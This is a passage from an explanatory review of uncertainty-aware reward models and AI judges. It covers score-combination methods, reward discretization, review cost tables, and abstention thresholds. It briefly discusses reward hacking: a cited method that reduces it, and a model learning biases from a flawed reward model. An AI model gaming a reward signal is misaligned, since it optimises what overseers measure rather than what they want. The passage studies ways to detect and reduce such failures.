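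Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five judges' scores to pick the best of 32 answers to mathematics problems. Of 120 test problems, 44 had at least one right answer among the 32. The plain average picked a right answer for 12 problems, and subtracting uncertainty or taking the lowest score did so for 13. These results are rough because the tiny model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right. They also compared two other judge models as possible stand-ins for the truth. The two models' scores correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a developer could not have confidently used either one to check whether an uncertainty penalty was working on the open-ended prompts.

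Some newer methods use uncertainty differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises an answer's reward more the further the answer is from what the language model produced before reinforcement learning. This addresses the kind of failure Eisenstein and colleagues describe, but not a bias that also affects familiar answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reduces the reward when members of the ensemble disagree with each other, or when human annotators do. It reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but in a simple grid world.

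In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat small differences in score as ties. When one popular reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, it gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. It gave a player who had not won −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. Their method uses dropout to estimate how much each score varies, then groups answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the raw ones, and was often much better.

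Grouping requires less of the signal, which only has to show the size of the random variation. But the theory relies on irrelevant preferences being small compared with real differences in quality, which may not be true for eulogies. In the earlier example, the raters' liking for length added 0.6 to a score whose random variation was 0.2, so grouping would probably keep the long eulogy ahead.

### The price of trust and of distrust

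Refusing to use the signal also costs money. Suppose people review all 500 eulogy verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, at $2 each, and always find the right answer. The reviews cost $1,000 and correct 25 errors if the signal carries over, or 125 if it fails as in the example above.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Accepting instead of reviewing, if the signal carries over | Accepting instead of reviewing, if it fails | How likely transfer must be for accepting to pay |
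|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Saves $750 | Loses $250 | More than 25% |
| $30 | Saves $250 | Loses $2,750 | More than 92% |
| $100 | Loses $1,500 | Loses $11,500 | Never pays |

When errors do little harm, a developer may be right to use the signal even if they think it probably doesn't transfer, but if errors did three times as much harm, the same developer would need to be nearly certain that it transfers. If the reviewers share the model's bias, they catch fewer errors, so reviewing is less useful than assumed in the table.

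Strict thresholds also discard many correct verdicts. In the test with different chatbots, raising the required agreement from 70% to 90% cut the share of comparisons Jung and colleagues' judges decided from 100% to 31.8%. For a million comparisons, that would leave about 682,000 for people to judge. The judges agreed with the majority 73% of the time when they never abstained, so roughly two thirds of their verdicts on those 682,000 would have matched the majority.

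In training, the alternative to an ensemble is a single reward model, which generally did worse in both of the 2023 studies. A developer can reasonably subtract uncertainty from the reward while also limiting how far training moves the language model and watching for changes in length and format. Relaxing those limits because the uncertainty is low would be unsafe. On matters of taste, a large uncertainty penalty can also favor a formulaic eulogy that every member of the ensemble scores as acceptable over an original one that gets mixed scores.

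Mistakes in training are also harder to undo. If a threshold accepts too many wrong verdicts, reviewers can discover this from a random sample and recheck what was accepted. But a language model that has learned to write the eulogies a biased reward model scores highly can carry that bias into every eulogy it writes until someone notices and retrains the model.
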